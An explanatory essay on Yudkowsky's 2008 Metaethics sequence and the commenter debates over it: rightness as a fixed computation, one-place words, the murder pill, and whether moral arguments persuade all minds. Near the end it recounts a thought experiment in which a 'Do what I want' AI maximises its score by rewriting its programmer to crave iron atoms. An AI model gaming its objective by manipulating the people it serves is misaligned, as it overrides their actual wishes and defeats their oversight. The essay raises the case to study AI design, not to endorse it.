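# What Did Yudkowsky's Metaethics Sequence Claim? The Debate on Overcoming Bias and LessWrong

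## What the 2008 posts said

In summer 2008 Eliezer Yudkowsky, an artificial intelligence researcher at the Singularity Institute, wrote a long series of blog posts about what people mean when they call an act right, a subject philosophers call metaethics. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Metaethics* describes it as the attempt to understand the presuppositions and commitments of moral thought, talk and practice. For example, whether a parent may steal bread for a hungry child is an ethical question, while metaethics is about what "may" means in that question and what, if anything, could make an answer true.

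The posts appeared on Overcoming Bias, a blog about errors in reasoning that Yudkowsky shared with the economist Robin Hanson, and later moved to the forum LessWrong. The LessWrong Wiki's *Metaethics sequence* gives their main dates as 20 June to 22 August 2008. Yudkowsky's *Metaethics* (2018), a collected edition, contains 38 of them. He did not present the theory itself until the twenty-sixth, *The Meaning of Right*, on 29 July. He opened that post by disclaiming responsibility for the confusion of anyone who started reading there. Under the dialogue *Does Your Morality Care What You Think?*, posted three days earlier, one reader commented that life was too short for Yudkowsky's posts and asked whether he and Hanson could keep separate blogs.

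Yudkowsky's interest in metaethics was practical. Since at least *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001), he had been trying to work out how to design an AI that would act benevolently, which he called a "Friendly" AI, and in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004) he tried to describe what such an AI should aim at. A person who wants to do right can mostly get by without a theory of what "right" means, but Yudkowsky thought he needed one because he had to make a physical system outside himself do what is right. In *No Universally Compelling Arguments* (June 2008), he warned against two shortcuts. One was the hope of finding a single great moral principle to program in, and the other was the hope that nobody need program anything because any sufficiently intelligent machine would discover morality unaided. He said that he had held a milder version of the second hope himself in 1996.

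He also wrote for readers who had no interest in building anything but feared that a scientific account of the mind would make life meaningless. He promised them that his theory would leave their ordinary morals and moral arguments unchanged.

### The standard terms

The later argument over the posts relied heavily on philosophers' labels for theories of this kind. *Cognitivism* is the view that moral sentences state things that can be true or false. For a cognitivist, "slavery is wrong" is a claim in the same sense as "slavery is expensive". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy contrasts this with non-cognitivism, the view that a person who says "slavery is wrong" is expressing an emotion, taking a stand or prescribing something, and asserts nothing that could be true or false. Cognitivism by itself is a fairly modest thesis, since a cognitivist may even think that every moral claim is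 false, much as an atheist thinks that every claim about what God commands is false.

*Moral realism* goes further, holding that some moral claims are true and, on the usual definition, true independently of anyone's attitudes. Slavery would then be wrong even if every person alive approved of it. *Moral subjectivism* holds that moral claims are made true by facts about minds or attitudes. On the crudest version, "slavery is wrong" is true when I say it because I disapprove of slavery. *Moral relativism* holds that the truth of a moral claim varies with the person or group making it, so "slavery is wrong" could be true when an abolitionist says it and false when a slaveholder does. In popular use, "relativism" is looser and often amounts to advice against judging other cultures. A view can be subjectivist without being relativist, though people often confuse the two. For example, if an act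 is wrong because God dislikes it, its wrongness depends on a mind but doesn't vary with the speaker.

### From "should" to a computation

Yudkowsky opened *The Meaning of Right* by setting aside the question of what rightness is and asking instead how a brain comes to label things right. He hoped that addressing this second question, which belongs to cognitive science, would make the first look easier.

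Yudkowsky started by observing that the label "should" spreads backward, from outcomes to the actions that bring them about. Suppose a train is bearing down on a child on the tracks, and flipping a switch will stop it. If someone should flip the switch, then, other things being equal, they should pull a string that flips the switch, and they should press a button that pulls the string. He thought this held even for moralities built on duty, since anyone with a duty to save the child has a duty to press the button. Some people can imagine discovering that human life has no value, but Yudkowsky found it much harder to imagine a morality on which we should save the child and should not do the thing that saves it. He noticed that in his years of trying to doubt everything, he had never thought to doubt that "should" spreads this way.

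The backward flow gives one way to answer "why?". A person should press the button because that pulls the string, which flips the switch, which stops the train, so that the child lives. Asked why the child should live, the person can reply in the same way that the child may grow up to be a scientist or a trading partner, but then the same question applies to scientists and trading partners. A general rule, such as that it is better for any child to live than to die, only moves the question to the rule. If every "should" gets its force from another "should", this doesn't explain how anything got that force in the first place.

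Yudkowsky had once taken this regress to show that all our moral beliefs might be mistaken, as the belief that slavery was just had been. By 2008 he thought the doubter was relying on unacknowledged beliefs about morality. Someone who knew nothing about morality would have no grounds for rejecting the rule "Do whatever Emperor Ming says", but the doubter does reject it. The doubter also assumes that moral claims need justifying, which is itself an opinion about morality. He concluded that the question has some content from the start, and that the task is to work out that content.

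After describing how morality looks to the person reasoning about it, he turned here to the mechanism that does the reasoning. A simple planning program can search from both ends. It works forward from its available actions, marking every situation it could reach, and backward from its goals, marking everything that leads to them. There is a plan where the two marks meet. The backward mark behaves very much like "should".

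He illustrated this with an imaginary machine for saving children. It marks situations in which the child lives as "leads-to-child-living". If situation X leads to a marked situation Y, the machine marks X too. It traces the mark back in this way until it reaches a sequence of actions it can perform, and then performs them. Suppose that "jump in the air" gets the mark. Yudkowsky divided this fact into an empirical part, about what jumping would cause, and a logical part, about what the tracing procedure yields in a world like that. The fact does not depend on what the machine does. If stomping left would also save the child, and the machine stomps left, it is still true that jumping would have worked.

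Yudkowsky used an arithmetical example to answer readers who might object that a mark inside a planner is not a real property of anything. In the example, people's brains automatically tag any group of objects with its remainder on division by five, although the people cannot count and have no idea how the tag arises. A group of 17 objects looks to them just like a group of 2. They would be wrong to suppose that the remainder is an extra physical ingredient, like an electric charge, or in his phrase a "tiny little XML tag" hanging off the objects (XML is a notation for attaching labels to data). But the remainder of 17 really is 2, and someone who reports it has told the others something they can check. They can also generalize about remainders, for example by noticing that groups with a remainder of 7 on division by ten have a remainder of 2 on division by five.

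He called such things derived properties. Redness is a more familiar example. The eye and brain do a great deal of processing to extract it from the light, but the apple is still red. A derived property needs a stable method of computing it, though the person using the method need not be able to describe it. Treating rightness as a derived property is also useful, which he thought might explain why brains do it. Someone who has found a waterskin to be a good idea on three hunts can conclude that it is a good idea on hunts in general, and need not plan the next one from scratch.

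For the child-saving machine, "should" stands for leads-to-child-living, while for a human it stands for a far larger set of questions. Yudkowsky gave only a sample of them, including whether everyone survived, how many people are happy, and whether they control their own lives. He called the whole set a big computation and said that people can't write theirs down, partly because it is so large and partly because they don't know what is in it, just as they can't list the neurons in their heads.

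Yudkowsky's big computation includes both what a person currently wants and the arguments that would sway them if they heard them. Present values therefore count as an approximation to the morality the person would hold after hearing every argument, "to whatever extent such an extrapolation is coherent". This allows for moral error. If an argument a slaveholder has never heard would turn them against slavery, they are already wrong about slavery by their own standard. Including these arguments also raises the awkward question of which influences on a mind are arguments and which are interference. In the post, Yudkowsky answers only briefly that the rightness-function itself settles what counts as an argument.

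This part of the theory is related to *extrapolated volition*, the idea in the title of his 2004 paper. A person's extrapolated volition is what they would want if they knew more and had thought longer. For example, a patient who asks for penicillin without knowing she is allergic to it would, if she knew, want a different drug. Yudkowsky mentioned the idea in *The Meaning of Right* but deferred it to another post. He did say that two people who argue about what is right are comparing approximations to what they would believe if they knew all the empirical facts and had a million years to think. He wrote that those final beliefs might or might not be much closer together than their current ones. The hypothesis that they would agree is called *convergence*, and he gave reasons to hope for it among humans but did not claim to have established it.

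### "Right" as a one-place word

Yudkowsky denied that "right" means "whatever my brain approves of", although the theory as described so far could be read that way. His denial relies on a distinction he had drawn a month earlier in *2-Place and 1-Place Words*.

Covers of old science fiction magazines often showed a bug-eyed monster carrying off a woman in a torn dress. Fred, an imaginary artist who paints such covers, sees nothing odd in this because he assumes the monster can see how attractive the woman is. He treats "sexy" as if it took one input, the thing admired, but it is a two-place word that also takes an admirer.

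Yudkowsky thought a second description of the same situation was equally valid. In this description, Fred and the monster, Bloogah, use different one-place words that sound alike. Fred's word stands for a function Yudkowsky labelled Sexiness_20934, on which the woman scores 5. Bloogah's word stands for Sexiness_72546, on which she scores 0.01 and a slime mold scores 3. All observers, including Bloogah, can agree on these numbers. A full specification of Sexiness_20934 would describe curves and skin texture but would not mention Fred, even though it is a fact about Fred that he uses this function.

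Programmers get from one description to the other by currying. Giving the two-place function "plus" only the number 2 produces a one-place function that adds 2 to its next input. Giving "sexiness" only Fred likewise produces Sexiness_20934.

Yudkowsky applied the distinction to a thought experiment by the philosopher Hilary Putnam, in which Twin Earth is exactly like Earth except that the clear liquid in its rivers is XYZ instead of H2O. If "water" takes a world as its input and returns whatever the clear liquid is there, then Twin Earth has water, and it is XYZ. If "water" means H2O, then Twin Earth has none. Philosophers call a word used in this second way a *rigid designator*, a term that refers to the same thing in every possible situation we describe with it. Yudkowsky did not use the phrase in these posts, though some of his readers later did.

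Yudkowsky said that "right" is a one-place word. It stands for one particular function, which evaluates a situation by whether the child lived, whether anyone else was killed, whether people are happy and free, and so on through a very long list. It does not take a person as a second input and give a verdict based on how that person chooses.

Yudkowsky had prepared for this argument in the 26 July dialogue between Obert, who thinks that morality is a given, and Subhan, who thinks that humans made it up. Obert accepts that if he came to like anchovy pizza, it would be right for him to eat it, but denies that if he came to like killing, it would be right for him to kill. When Subhan asks what the difference is, Obert replies that the reason to eat the pizza was always that he would enjoy it, whereas the reason not to kill is that the victim has an inner life, which a change in Obert's tastes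 would not affect. Subhan makes the good objection that Obert is using his present brain to imagine wanting to kill, so he naturally still judges killing wrong, and this proves nothing about a fact outside him. Obert answers that a neutrino storm might make him say that 2 + 3 = 6, but his brain would then be computing something other than arithmetic.

The example that readers remembered from *The Meaning of Right* is a pill that would make Yudkowsky want to kill people. He wrote that if someone slipped him this pill, killing people would still not be right, because "right", when he says it, refers to a one-place function whose output does not depend on the state of his brain in the imagined world. Subhan's explanation was that Yudkowsky is judging the imagined world with his current brain, but Yudkowsky said this was not the only reason. He added that he might well kill people after taking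 the pill, but something other than morality would then be controlling his actions.

The example is about what a person speaking now can truly say of the drugged man. It leaves open what the drugged man would mean if he called killing "right". The case of Fred and Bloogah suggests a possible answer, that he would be using the old sound for a new function, but the post does not spell this out.

Yudkowsky thought that fixing "right" in this way let him answer a century-old challenge to theories like his. G. E. Moore had argued that no account of goodness in terms of natural facts could capture what we think when we call something good. If someone proposes that to be good is to be pleasant, a person who understands both words can still sensibly wonder whether a pleasant thing is good, but not whether it is pleasant. Moore held that the question would stay open whatever natural property replaced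 pleasantness. His objection seems to apply to Yudkowsky's big computation too, since we can ask why we should think that what it picks out is right.

He replied that "that big function" and "right" are two pointers to the same computation, using "pointer" in the programmer's sense of an address where something can be found. With perfect knowledge, a person could write out in full what each points to, and the question would become "A = A". We lack that knowledge, which is presumably why it feels like a question. He thought "Why is happiness good?" was already somewhat like this, and compared it to asking why 4 = 4, whereas "Why does 2 + 2 = 4?" at least leaves something to work out.

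Academic philosophers have made similar replies. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, many of Moore's critics point out that a person can intelligibly wonder whether water is H2O, although being water is nothing other than being H2O. This weakens Moore's argument because it shows that whether two things are identical can be an open question even when they are. It doesn't establish that "right" stands for a vast computation of the kind Yudkowsky described, so that claim depends on the rest of his case.

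### Truth without universal persuasion

According to the posts, moral claims can be plainly true. "Killing that man was not right" reports the output of a definite function, much as "the remainder is 2" does, and the speaker can be correct or mistaken. The posts also say that no argument, moral or otherwise, would persuade every possible mind. Many later readers had trouble believing both claims at once.

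Yudkowsky defended the second in *No Universally Compelling Arguments*, for reasons that aren't specific to morality. A mind is a physical system. Suppose that one of its transistors goes to +3 volts when it accepts some argument. An engineer could in principle build a nearly identical mind in which a little grey man climbs out of a trapdoor under the transistor at that moment and sets it to −3 volts. The new mind would hear the same argument and not accept it. Yudkowsky concluded that the power to compel belongs to the minds that process arguments rather than to the arguments themselves.

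He meant this to cover reasoning about matters of fact as well, although *No Universally Compelling Arguments in Math or Science*, a 2013 LessWrong post, noted that he gave few examples. In one example, two minds draw four red balls and one white ball from a barrel. The first puts the chance that the next ball is red at 5/7, and the second puts it at 2/7. Both followed the rules of probability correctly, but they started from different assumptions about the barrel. If a claim were personal opinion just because some possible mind could not be persuaded of it, then "the sky is blue" would be personal opinion too.

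Yudkowsky expected arguments to settle many moral disagreements among humans, because human brains are so alike. For example, three people who find a pie and wonder how to split it will all think of thirds. If one of them is a psychopath who insists on the whole pie, argument may not persuade him. Yudkowsky thought a third each would still be fair, because fairness does not mean "what everyone thinks is fair".

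He expected nothing of the kind outside humanity. His standard example is the *paperclip maximizer*, an imagined mind that cares only about the number of paperclips. A moral argument would not change what it does, even if it made no mistake about what is right. Similarly, Bloogah could correctly work out the woman's score on Fred's function, Sexiness_20934, and still use a different function to decide whom to carry off.

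Yudkowsky saw that this would disappoint anyone who wanted morality to have a source beyond human beings, and he doubted that they should want one. *The Moral Void*, from the end of June, asks such readers to imagine finding the universe's morality written on a stone tablet that reads "Pain Is Good". In *Changing Your Metaethics*, two days before the main post, he added that even someone with orders from God has to decide whether to obey them.

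*Sorting Pebbles Into Correct Heaps*, a parable posted on 10 August, is his fullest picture of a perfectly definite standard that does not move outsiders. The pebblesorters are a species that cares only about making correct heaps of pebbles and scattering incorrect ones, but they cannot say what makes a heap correct. Early in their history they built heaps of 23 and 29. Then a leader named Biko declared 91 correct, and their thinkers took centuries to see that it was not. Two nations fought a nuclear war over heaps of 1957, and the war ended when a philosopher set a heap of 103 beside a heap of 19. Yudkowsky never uses the word "prime", and leaves the reader to notice that 91 is 7 times 13 and that 1957 is 19 times 103.

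The pebblesorters are about to build artificial intelligences. A few cynics, the Heap Relativists, say that nothing makes 91 really incorrect and that a machine might favor heaps of 8. Everyone else thinks a mind stupid enough to favor heaps of 8 would be too stupid to be dangerous, so they go ahead without precautions. Seen from outside, the relativists are right about what the machine might favor, though they are wrong about 91. A human reader can check in a few seconds that a heap of 1957 is incorrect in the pebblesorters' sense, yet feel no urge to scatter it.

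## The first readers' objections, July 2008

Many of the first readers to comment on *The Meaning of Right* liked most of the post. One was quite convinced until it came to how widely its morality applied, and another, Nick Tarleton, began with "Bravo. But". Yudkowsky had written that when he says "that big function" and his reader says "right", both are referring to the same computation, and these commenters tended to ask how he could tell.

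### Hanson's dilemma

Robin Hanson, who shared the blog with Yudkowsky, had a more basic complaint: the post had no summary. He wrote that people who write long books should still give their readers a few sentences stating the core claims, even if those sentences rely on concepts that the book explains. Yudkowsky agreed that the post needed a summary, but he thought it wiser to write first and summarize afterward, because otherwise he was never quite sure what to summarize.

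Readers tried to state Yudkowsky's position themselves. A commenter called Zubon proposed "There is nothing else", a phrase from the post. It captures Yudkowsky's advice to go on with ordinary moral argument but leaves out his theory of what "right" stands for. The moral philosopher Toby Ord suggested that "I should X" means that I would attempt to X if I were fully informed. In *Morality as Fixed Computation*, published that August, Yudkowsky wrote that if a professional like Ord hadn't understood the theory, then he himself had better try again to explain it.

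Hanson also asked what the arguments included in the big computation would sway a person to do, which the post had left vague. If all the relevant arguments would lead a woman who eats meat to give it up, then morality is what she would want if she had thought everything through. But if they would only lead her to agree that eating meat is "wrong", and she would carry on eating it, we still need to know what she has agreed to. The theory's explanation of moral words would then rely on a moral word that it hadn't explained.

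Yudkowsky didn't explicitly choose between the two. He replied that we need a separate word for the part of our values that is interpersonal and prosocial, and on which we expect agreement to some extent. Other values can outweigh this part when a person considers everything they care about. People often call this part "morality" too, which he thought would be confusing.

His reply fits the first reading better. If "right" covers everything that goes into the weighing, then a woman who says she shouldn't eat meat, and eats it, may be using "shouldn't" for the interpersonal part alone. But the first reading doesn't fit perfectly either, because Yudkowsky says something other than morality would control him after the murder pill. So "right" can't simply mean whatever would move a person to act, at least once someone has tampered with that person. This leaves a narrower version of Hanson's question,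 about which of the things that would move a person count as arguments and which as pills.

Commenters were still replying to Hanson years later. One doubted that his second reading was coherent, because a person who fully accepted an infinitely wise argument for doing something would find it very uncomfortable not to do it. But people can judge an act right and still not do it.

Yudkowsky's remark about interpersonal values also drew a question that applies to much of the rest of the thread. Even if evolution gave most of us some values on which we expect agreement, are we built to agree after enough discussion, or is that expectation mistaken?

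### Whose computation?

Andy Wood accepted that "right" is a one-place word, which he took to mean that it refers to a specific set of values no matter who is asking, but he couldn't find any way to determine which set. He shared Yudkowsky's view of happiness, human life and service to others, and could have written at length about why they are good, but he did not know how to make these reasons universal. He asked in what sense a man who pursues his own happiness more ruthlessly is less right, beyond disagreeing with him.

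Tarleton put the problem in terms of Yudkowsky's pointers. When another person says "right", the word points to that person's big function, which may differ from Yudkowsky's. Tarleton was happy to call "Eliezer-right" objective. But ordinary speakers assume that everyone means the same thing by plain "right", and he didn't see how this theory, or any sensible one, could allow for that. Yudkowsky had promised that his theory would leave ordinary morality as it was, and Tarleton thought this was the one place where it didn't, though that didn't bother him.

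Another commenter wrote the objection out in symbols. Yudkowsky had taken a two-place function, Rightness(person, act), and put a one-place function in its stead, roughly:

Eliezer's_big_computation(X) = happiness(X) + survival(X) + justice(X) + individuality(X) + …

But someone else may define another:

God's_big_computation(X) = submission(X) + conquest of heathens(X) + worship of God(X) + …

Both are one-place functions. The commenter argued that choosing between them is just the old problem of deciding which acts are right, applied to functions instead of acts. Another reader noticed that Yudkowsky's argument works equally well for a psychopath who loves killing. Presumably he too could say that a pill to make him gentle would not change what is right, since by "right" he would mean the function he has now.

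These readers had a good point about the form of the theory. If "right" is a one-place word, a speaker's standard stays the same even if that speaker changes, but it doesn't follow that any two speakers have the same standard. Yudkowsky needed a claim about human psychology to show that.

Tom McCabe thought Wood could find an answer in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (CEV), Yudkowsky's proposal for an AI to extrapolate the volition of humanity as a whole and act on the wishes that cohere. McCabe suggested that the closer an algorithm comes to humanity's CEV, the closer it should come to rightness. Wood could then compare two approximations, but he would have a single target only if people's extrapolated wishes agreed.

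The commenter who had written out the two formulas expected CEV to return something more like God's computation, because that is closer to what the six billion people then alive believed. This overlooks that CEV is based on what people would want if they knew more. As another reader put it, CEV would replace the false belief that God is real with a true one and then work out the consequences.

The same reader saw a limit to this, though. If magic rewrote large parts of everyone's brain overnight and altered all the records to match, the old rightness function would still exist in the abstract, but nobody could access it. By contrast, people who woke up believing that 2 + 2 = 5 would soon notice their bridges falling down. So Yudkowsky's comparison with arithmetic may be fair about whether a moral claim has a definite answer, but it's weaker on how anyone who had lost the standard could find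 it again.

### The passage Yudkowsky added

Yudkowsky responded to these first comments by adding a passage to the post. In it he told anyone who had hoped that morality would be universalizable, "sorry, that one I really can't give back". Philosophers usually call a moral judgment universalizable if making it commits the speaker to judging all relevantly similar cases alike, and a one-place function is compatible with that. Yudkowsky was instead giving up the hope that moral arguments would persuade every possible mind. The examples of the three people with the pie and of the paperclip maximizer both come from this passage, so the first commenters had not seen them.

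Yudkowsky was more hopeful about agreement among "neurologically intact" humans. He cited the similarity of their brains and the intuitions about symmetry and simplicity that people use in moral arguments. He thought it reasonable to doubt that any present disagreement between such people is really unresolvable. Politics and game theory might prevent violence with a psychopath who wants the whole pie, but he did not count that as agreement on values. Someone might persuade the psychopath to take a pill that would make him more human, but Yudkowsky left open whether the others could rightly force him to take it. He also admitted that he should have written about interpersonal morality first, and made it the subject of his next post, later the same day.

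The passage partly answers Wood, who had asked how to make his values universal. According to the passage, he can't, but he can still call the ruthless man wrong, just as giving each person a third of the pie is still fair when the psychopath disagrees. Whether this satisfies Wood depends on whether he wanted a standard that the ruthless man would also have to recognize.

The added passage does less to answer Tarleton, who wanted to know how "right" could mean the same thing to everyone if people's functions differ. Yudkowsky conceded in it that two people might still disagree after a million years of thought, but did not say what they would then be arguing about. He replied more fully on moral disagreement in August. Zubon, who read the post after the addition, still thought that there was a right-Eliezer and a right-Robin, and that even if their values matched to 42 decimal places, a difference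 in the 43rd could mean a great deal of suffering when the numbers were large enough. The passage does not mention Hanson's dilemma.

The paperclip maximizer set off a separate argument. A persistent critic called Caledonian objected that mathematicians routinely prove things about infinitely large sets, so the size of the space of possible minds can't prevent universal arguments. Another reader explained that Yudkowsky was writing about arguments addressed to minds, whereas mathematicians aren't trying to convince the sets. Larry D'Anna added that for any supposedly universal argument, he could devise a mind that it wouldn't convince. Caledonian found this trivial. A commenter called Roko, who believed in a canonical system of values, had at first simply written that he disagreed. He now said that Yudkowsky's claim was trivially true but missed the point, since there could be a true morality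 that some minds were not rational enough to follow.

Mike Blume tested the hope of human agreement on two cases. He asked whether the CEV of a father whose people practise female genital cutting would imply that his daughter should be spared, and whether the CEV of a petty thief would imply that the thief shouldn't have Blume's iPod. Yudkowsky answered that if he were building a Friendly AI, he would aim to extrapolate across gaps at least as wide as the one between Archimedes and the modern world. At the very least, he said, we should imagine the father knowing the different lives his daughter might lead as though he had lived them himself, and the thief having read everything in the Library of Congress. He admitted that this was hardly helpful in everyday moral reasoning.

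A commenter called TGGP was unconvinced, because the women who carry out the cutting have commonly undergone it themselves. Someone replied that these women therefore don't know the true difference between the two possible lives. TGGP said that "true difference" sounded like "no true Scotsman", the trick of dismissing every counterexample, and asked whether anyone had ever known the difference between two possible lives. Even a person who lived one and then the other would probably see them differently depending on which came first. The women are not a clean counterexample, since they have lived only one of the lives. But if nobody could ever have the knowledge the prediction assumes, it's hard to see what could count for or against it.

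A commenter named Marcello raised a similar worry about how the order of arguments could affect a single person. Which arguments a person came to trust might depend on which they heard first, on their mood, or on whether they had just had coffee. They could then settle on any of several sets of values, or never settle at all, and there would be no single ideal for their present values to approximate. I find this more troubling for the theory than Tarleton's objection, because the similarity of human brains doesn't answer it. The post's proviso about coherence allows for the possibility, but Yudkowsky didn't say there what "right" would mean if a person's extrapolation had little coherence.

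### Morality_8472 or Morality_11283

A commenter called Allan quoted from the added passage but still wasn't satisfied. He understood that Morality_8472 (a label in the style of Sexiness_20934) has a definite meaning, so whether an act is right according to it is an objective fact. But he objected, "The problem is why we should choose it over Morality_11283." He found it hardly helpful to be told that Morality_8472 is correct according to itself, and concluded that Yudkowsky had produced "another type of anti-realist relativism".

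Yudkowsky pointed out that Allan had just used the word "should", and asked what it meant if not Morality_8472 or some other Morality_X. He also asked how Allan expected to choose between successor moralities without an initial morality to choose with.

This is a good reply to anyone who thinks we can choose between moralities without already relying on one. If Allan's "should" already expresses a morality, then he is asking what that morality recommends, and he can use ordinary moral argument to find out. Allan presumably wanted a "should" that belonged to neither candidate morality. Yudkowsky challenged him to say what that would be, but the challenge doesn't prove that nobody could. A later comment in the thread proposed "whatever is rationally preferable", on the grounds that moral philosophers already have ethically neutral norms of reasoning. That is at least a possible meaning for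 "should", but its defender would still have to show that neutral norms favor one morality over another, which the comment did not attempt.

Allan also thought that morality could have an objective foundation even if a paperclip maximizer would never accept it. Yudkowsky replied that this just amounts to defining "should" as an abstract computation and then saying that minds which follow another rule are not choosing on the basis of morality. He said he had done that himself, and asked in what further sense Allan's morality would be objective. Allan answered that for any objective fact there are presumably possible minds who could never be convinced of it. Yudkowsky had argued much the same in June, so the two agreed that a truth need not persuade everyone. Allan never said what his foundation would add to a computation.

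Allan's relativist label is harder to assess. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral subjectivism versus moral relativism* attributes relativism's variation in truth to an essential indexical element in moral claims, like "I" or "here". The Stanford Encyclopedia's *Supplement to Moral Anti-Realism* counts this as anti-realist relativism if whatever makes the difference between speakers depends on minds. If Yudkowsky and Allan have different big computations, the same sentence could be true when one says it and false when the other does because of how their brains work, and Allan has a case. If all humans share one computation, the problem arises only with aliens and machines. Yudkowsky could then say that the alien is using a different word that sounds the same, as with the two meanings of "bank", and that recognizing this doesn't make him a relativist.

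### The speaker inside the function

One commenter with a background in functional programming thought that many people were misunderstanding the one-place function. The commenter read it as a *closure*, a function that stores some of its inputs. Filling in Ann as the person in Rightness(person, situation) gives Rightness_Ann(situation), which takes only a situation but still depends on Ann. The commenter concluded that the one-place function is "one's subjective morality, and not some objective version".

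This is very different from a standard that everyone shares. Suppose Ann says it would be right to break a certain promise, and Ben says it wouldn't. If they both use "right" to mean the same function, Right(situation), at least one of them is mistaken. If the word's meaning implicitly depends on the speaker, Ann is talking about Rightness_Ann and Ben about Rightness_Ben, and they may both be correct.

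The commenter was right that which function a speaker uses depends on the speaker. But the function, like Sexiness_20934, doesn't refer to the speaker. In programming terms, a closure can store a copy of Ann's values as they were when she spoke, or it can store a link to Ann and look up her values every time it runs. With a link, a pill that changed Ann's values would change what is right in her sense of the word, which Yudkowsky used the murder pill to deny. The pill wouldn't affect a copy, so a copy is much closer to what he meant. This still leaves open whether Ann's copy and Ben's are the same.

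Another reader took the one-place function to be a single standard for the whole world. This reader argued that if we wrote every input and output of the ideal function on a stone tablet, the tablet would contain perfect moral wisdom, and we ought to follow it whenever our own judgment disagreed. In this reader's view, Yudkowsky had rediscovered the idea that morality is the will of God, with a giant stone tablet in place of God. Tarleton replied that the tablet would state what Yudkowsky himself would conclude if he were perfectly informed and rational, so of course Yudkowsky should follow it, but it wasn't clear he was saying everyone else should. Tarleton thought Yudkowsky would be easier to understand if he wrote "I judge that murder is wrong even if...". That wording would have shown whose judgment it was, but it also suggests that Yudkowsky is merely judging with his present brain,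 which he had denied.

A commenter using the name Unknown argued that, because everyone has a slightly different function, Yudkowsky's theory morally obliged him to build an AI that followed his personal morality. Unknown added that the theory also obliged everyone else to stop him, since his morality was immoral by their standards. Yudkowsky replied that he could "be nice in defiance of morality itself", then explained that he meant he disagreed with Unknown about what his own morality obliged him to do, since a morality more complicated than a paperclip maximizer's need not require its owner to take over the world.

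Sebastian Hagen also doubted that his function was quite the same as Yudkowsky's, but he would rather settle for an acceptable compromise than see civilization crushed by something entirely alien. Unknown came around to the idea that everyone's function might contain terms favoring compromise, and that all the functions might give the same result once these terms were included. This is a sensible answer to the practical worry, since people can agree on what to do without starting from identical values, but it doesn't answer Tarleton's question about what the word means.

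### Ord and the shot bystander

Ord's first comment under *The Meaning of Right* concerned the earlier claim that "should" flows backward from outcomes to the actions that cause them. Suppose the only way to press the button and save the child is to shoot someone, who will then fall on it. Ord thought this would make the whole plan impermissible. If we start by judging that we should save the child and trace the "should" backward, we have to stop at the shooting, and we find that we shouldn't have judged that we should save the child. He agreed that if we should do X, all things considered, then we should do everything necessary for X, but he argued that we can't know we should do X until we have evaluated those other things.

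He recommended looking forward instead, by searching the available paths and choosing the best, as the philosopher Fred Feldman had described in *Doing the Best We Can*. Someone who believes in strict duties can also rank paths this way, because they can count a killing against a path for reasons unrelated to its results.

Yudkowsky thought a consequentialist could easily handle the case, because wrongness flows backward from the shooting just as rightness flows backward from the button, and the wrongness outweighs the rightness. He thought many human rules for such conflicts, like "the end doesn't justify the means", make sense as corrections for human biases. People tend to overestimate their chances of achieving their end and underestimate the harm of dangerous means, especially when those means involve taking power for themselves. He added that, despite all his preparation, there seemed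 to be many other topics he should have posted on first.

Ord replied that philosophers use "good" and "bad", or speak of reasons for and against, when things can be added together, and don't use "right" and "wrong" for this. Yudkowsky might have meant that any earlier wrong act overrides a later right one, but a consequentialist couldn't use that rule, because a consequentialist needs to know how good and how bad the two events are. To use invented numbers, if saving the child is worth 10 and the shooting is worth −15, the path totals −5, which is worse than the 0 for doing nothing. The total is the same in either order, so Ord asked why we should say that we add up the goodness in reverse chronological order.

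The original claim partly allowed for this example, because Yudkowsky had said that "should" flows backward all else being equal and with no further consequences, and the bystander's death is a major further consequence. Hagen suggested in a separate comment that a brain might work backward because searching from both ends at once saves a lot of computation when there are very many possible actions. That is a good reason to look for plans this way, but a planner that finds the shooting plan still has to weigh it as a whole before deciding whether to carry it out. Yudkowsky could have accepted Ord's correction and kept his account of "right", since a fixed computation can score whole paths as well as outcomes.

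## Yudkowsky's August 2008 replies and his account of why they failed

Yudkowsky published a new explanation every few days in August 2008. He wrote most of them for readers who thought he had made rightness depend on what people want. On 19 August he admitted that the explanations had failed and offered a theory of why.

### The calculator that reports on itself

In *Morality as Fixed Computation*, Yudkowsky responded to Toby Ord's suggested summary, that "I should X" means I would attempt to X if I were fully informed. He answered with a problem in AI design because that was closer to how he had reached his view.

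Yudkowsky imagines programmers trying to build an AI on the principle "Do what I want". The AI scores 20 points if its programmer weakly wants X and there are 20 of X, and 60 points if the programmer strongly wants Y and there are 30 of Y. It scores nothing for making things the programmer doesn't want. The programmer starts out weakly wanting X, which is hard to get, while Y is something easy to make, such as iron atoms. The AI scores highest by altering the programmer to crave iron atoms and making a great many of them.

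Yudkowsky didn't think a patch would help. If the AI ignores how strongly the programmer wants things, it can still gain by making the programmer want something it is almost certain to deliver. If it may not modify the programmer at all, it can't talk to the programmer, since talking to people changes them. He thought the principle itself was wrong, because people don't judge futures that way. If they did, they would be glad to have someone change them to want whatever is easiest to provide.

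Yudkowsky compared two calculators. When someone presses 2, + and 3, a Type 1 calculator works out the sum of 2 and 3, so only 5 is correct. A Type 2 calculator works out what it will itself display, so whatever it displays is correct, even 54. Yudkowsky thought people were like the Type 1 calculator. Someone deciding what to do wonders what will save their friends or let everyone have more fun, not what they will end up deciding. Ord's summary gets this wrong, because it implies that a pill that changed what a fully informed person would attempt would also change what that person should do.

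Yudkowsky instead proposed that "I should X" means that X answers a particular question, which begins "What will save my people? How can we all have more fun?" and goes on through about a thousand other things. The question stays the same when the person's wants change.

Ord was glad to see his summary rejected, since he thought the view it described was false. But he wanted to know where a given person's question comes from. Yudkowsky replied that this could mean several things. He said that evolution and culture caused the person to have the question, and that an AI could learn it by examining the person's brain. In his view, the question itself justifies a particular answer.

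Ord then gave a simple case. Mary cares only about her own pleasure, but if she heard certain arguments she would come to care about everyone's, and no further argument would change her mind. Ord asked whether her question is what maximizes her own pleasure or what maximizes the sum of pleasure. Yudkowsky answered that it includes both her present concern and her responsiveness to the arguments. He thought the ordinary word "should" takes that responsiveness into account, so for Mary it refers to where the arguments would lead, which may well be the sum of pleasure. Ord's rejected summary gives the same answer. The two accounts differ only when something other than an argument changes Mary, which is why Yudkowsky's distinction between arguments and pills matters so much.

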